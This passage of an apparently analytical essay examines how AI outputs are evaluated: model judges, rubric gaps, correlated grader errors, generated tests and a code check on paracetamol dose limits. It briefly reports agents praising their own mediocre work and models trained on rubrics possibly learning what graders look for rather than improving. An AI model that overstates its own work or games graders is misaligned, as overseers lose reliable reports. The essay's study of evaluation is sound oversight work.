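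Length is harder to separate from quality. Around 70% of HealthBench's criteria award points, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them, whether it is more complete or just lists everything that might count. For this reason, HealthBench Professional has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses in its comparison of medical benchmarks. The text around a program also has some effect on judges' accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues removed the comments from the code, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, and when they showed judges the full reply, it rose to 71.4%. Comments may help a judge understand a program, even though they don't change what it does.

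Anthropic says that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that a separate evaluator is still inclined to be generous towards text from language models, but it gives no figures. Dixit and Hosseini's data allow a rough test, because two of the models that produced answers for their study also served as graders.

| Grader | Qwen3.8 27B's answers | GLM-5.3 Flash's answers | GLM's lead |
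|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 | 53.3 | 7.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 48.2 | 54.2 | 6.0 |

GLM's lead was larger when Qwen did the grading, both here and on a benchmark of 1,215 mental-health conversations (3.3 points compared with 2.0). If each model favoured itself, the lead would have been smaller. The differences are small enough to be chance, and this covers only two models, but there is no sign of self-preference. Yes-or-no criteria written by physicians may leave less room for it than a question like "how good is this design?"

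### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of errors, and a developer accepts work only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors. If they miss the same errors, both will miss 20%, and the second evaluator adds nothing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 9%.

The second evaluator also rejects some good work. If each evaluator independently rejects 10% of it, together they reject 19%. It is therefore worth measuring how many of the first evaluator's misses the second one catches before paying for it, because its overall accuracy doesn't show this.

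CodeJudgeBench provides some evidence of shared errors. On the hardest program pairs, 21 of the 26 judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is partly because Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if their strongest judges often got it wrong. But judges presumably too weak to help choose the pairs also fell below 50%. Self-Taught-70B, for example, got 72% of the easy pairs right and 43% of the hard ones. If the hard pairs were only difficult, a weak judge should score about 50% on them. The lower scores suggest that something about the wrong program leads many judges to choose it.

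Model graders also agree with each other more than physicians do. On HealthBench Professional, Dixit and Hosseini found that model graders agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians' verdicts on the original HealthBench give a kappa of about 0.36. The two benchmarks use different criteria, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a second model that agrees this closely with the first is unlikely to catch many of its mistakes.

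### Answers written to satisfy the rubric

Rubrics are also used to train models. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites work in which rewarding a model for meeting weighted criteria substantially improved its HealthBench score. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes a medical model trained with rubrics and evaluated partly on HealthBench's hard questions. Such training may well produce better answers, but if the training criteria resemble the test criteria, a higher score could also mean that the model has learned what graders look for, just as an agent can learn the visible tests.

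Gaps in a rubric matter here because a model loses no points for omitting something the rubric doesn't require. In 89% of conversations in Dixit and Hosseini's study, most of the five models judged that the rubric lacked some requirement implied by the question. Language models asked to look for omissions probably report too many, but HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per conversation, so many of the gaps are probably real.

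Rajasekaran saw a version of this in page design. He gave the generator and the evaluator the same four criteria, which included phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", and the designs began to resemble one another. The evaluator's scores generally rose with each revision, but he sometimes preferred a page from the middle of a run to the final one. The obvious precaution is to withhold some criteria from the generator and have somebody who didn't write the rubric look at the final result.

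### Asking a judge what a test could settle

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, an ICLR 2026 study, evaluated models that predict whether code is correct and models that write tests for it. Both approaches struggled on harder problems, but combining them consistently worked better than using either alone. Test suites were also more accurate and varied when the model wrote tests one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, than when it wrote them independently.

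CodeJudgeBench shows roughly how much accuracy a judge loses by not running the code. Its best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right answer 82% of the time. The benchmark's own tests score 100% by definition, because they decided which programs counted as right, so a developer who had those tests would have no reason to ask a judge. Newer models would probably do better, but running the tests would still be cheaper.

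Judges that only read the code also reject good programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models often rejected the correct one. Asking them to explain the verdict and propose a fix made them err more often, perhaps because a request for a fix implies that something is broken. Jin and Chen suggest running both the original program and the model's "fixed" version on tests. If the original passes, the model's objection was probably unfounded.

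Tests written by a model can also be too strict. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports suites that caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. The models that wrote them were fairly small, so current models may do much better. Most of the wrong rejections came from suites that also rejected the reference solution. Among suites that accepted it, the rate of wrong rejections was at most 5%, so running a generated suite on one program known to be correct is well worth doing.

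Model judges can still be useful for checking code. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that they selected training examples about as well as structured test suites did, though errors are presumably more acceptable in a training set than in a patch about to be merged. A judge can also interpret test results. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system in which models read a failed test, its output and the code change, then assess whether the failure reveals a real bug. Their most confident false-alarm verdicts were correct over 98% of the time.

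### Moving a dose limit into a test

Some of a medical answer can go through a test too. Suppose an AI system tells an adult to take 1,000 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen) every four hours. The usual adult limit is 4,000 mg a day. A physician or a model grader might notice the problem, but a program can simply multiply:

```python
import math

MAX_MG_PER_DAY = 4_000

def within_daily_limit(mg_per_dose, hours_between_doses):
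    doses = math.ceil(24 / hours_between_doses)
    return mg_per_dose * doses <= MAX_MG_PER_DAY
```

Six doses make 6,000 mg, so the answer fails. The number of doses has to be rounded up, because a patient taking one dose every five hours can take five in a day, or 5,000 mg. Rounding 24/5 down to four would give 4,000 mg and a false pass.

The test needs numbers, but the answer may only give the dose as "two tablets". A model could extract the dose from the text, but its mistakes would affect the verdict. It is safer to have the AI system put the drug, dose and interval in separate fields and build the sentence from those. An answer with no dose should go to an evaluator, because a missing number isn't evidence that the advice is safe.

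*PhysicianBench*, as *InclusionMed* describes it, already divides the work in this way. Its 100 cases ask agents to work in electronic health records, and its 670 checkpoints combine programs that inspect the record with rubrics for reasoning and documentation. The same division for advice about medicines might look like this:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The daily total is within the limit | Code-based test |
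| The drug isn't on the patient's allergy list | Code-based test on the record |
| The next warfarin dose is no larger than the prescribed one | Code-based test on the record |
| The limit is right for this patient, who has liver disease | A physician or pharmacist |
| A worried patient will understand the explanation | An evaluator with a rubric |
| No combination of medicines gets past the limit | Adversarial probing, for example with a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol |

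With the third test in place, answer B would fail before the grader counted any points for its good advice.
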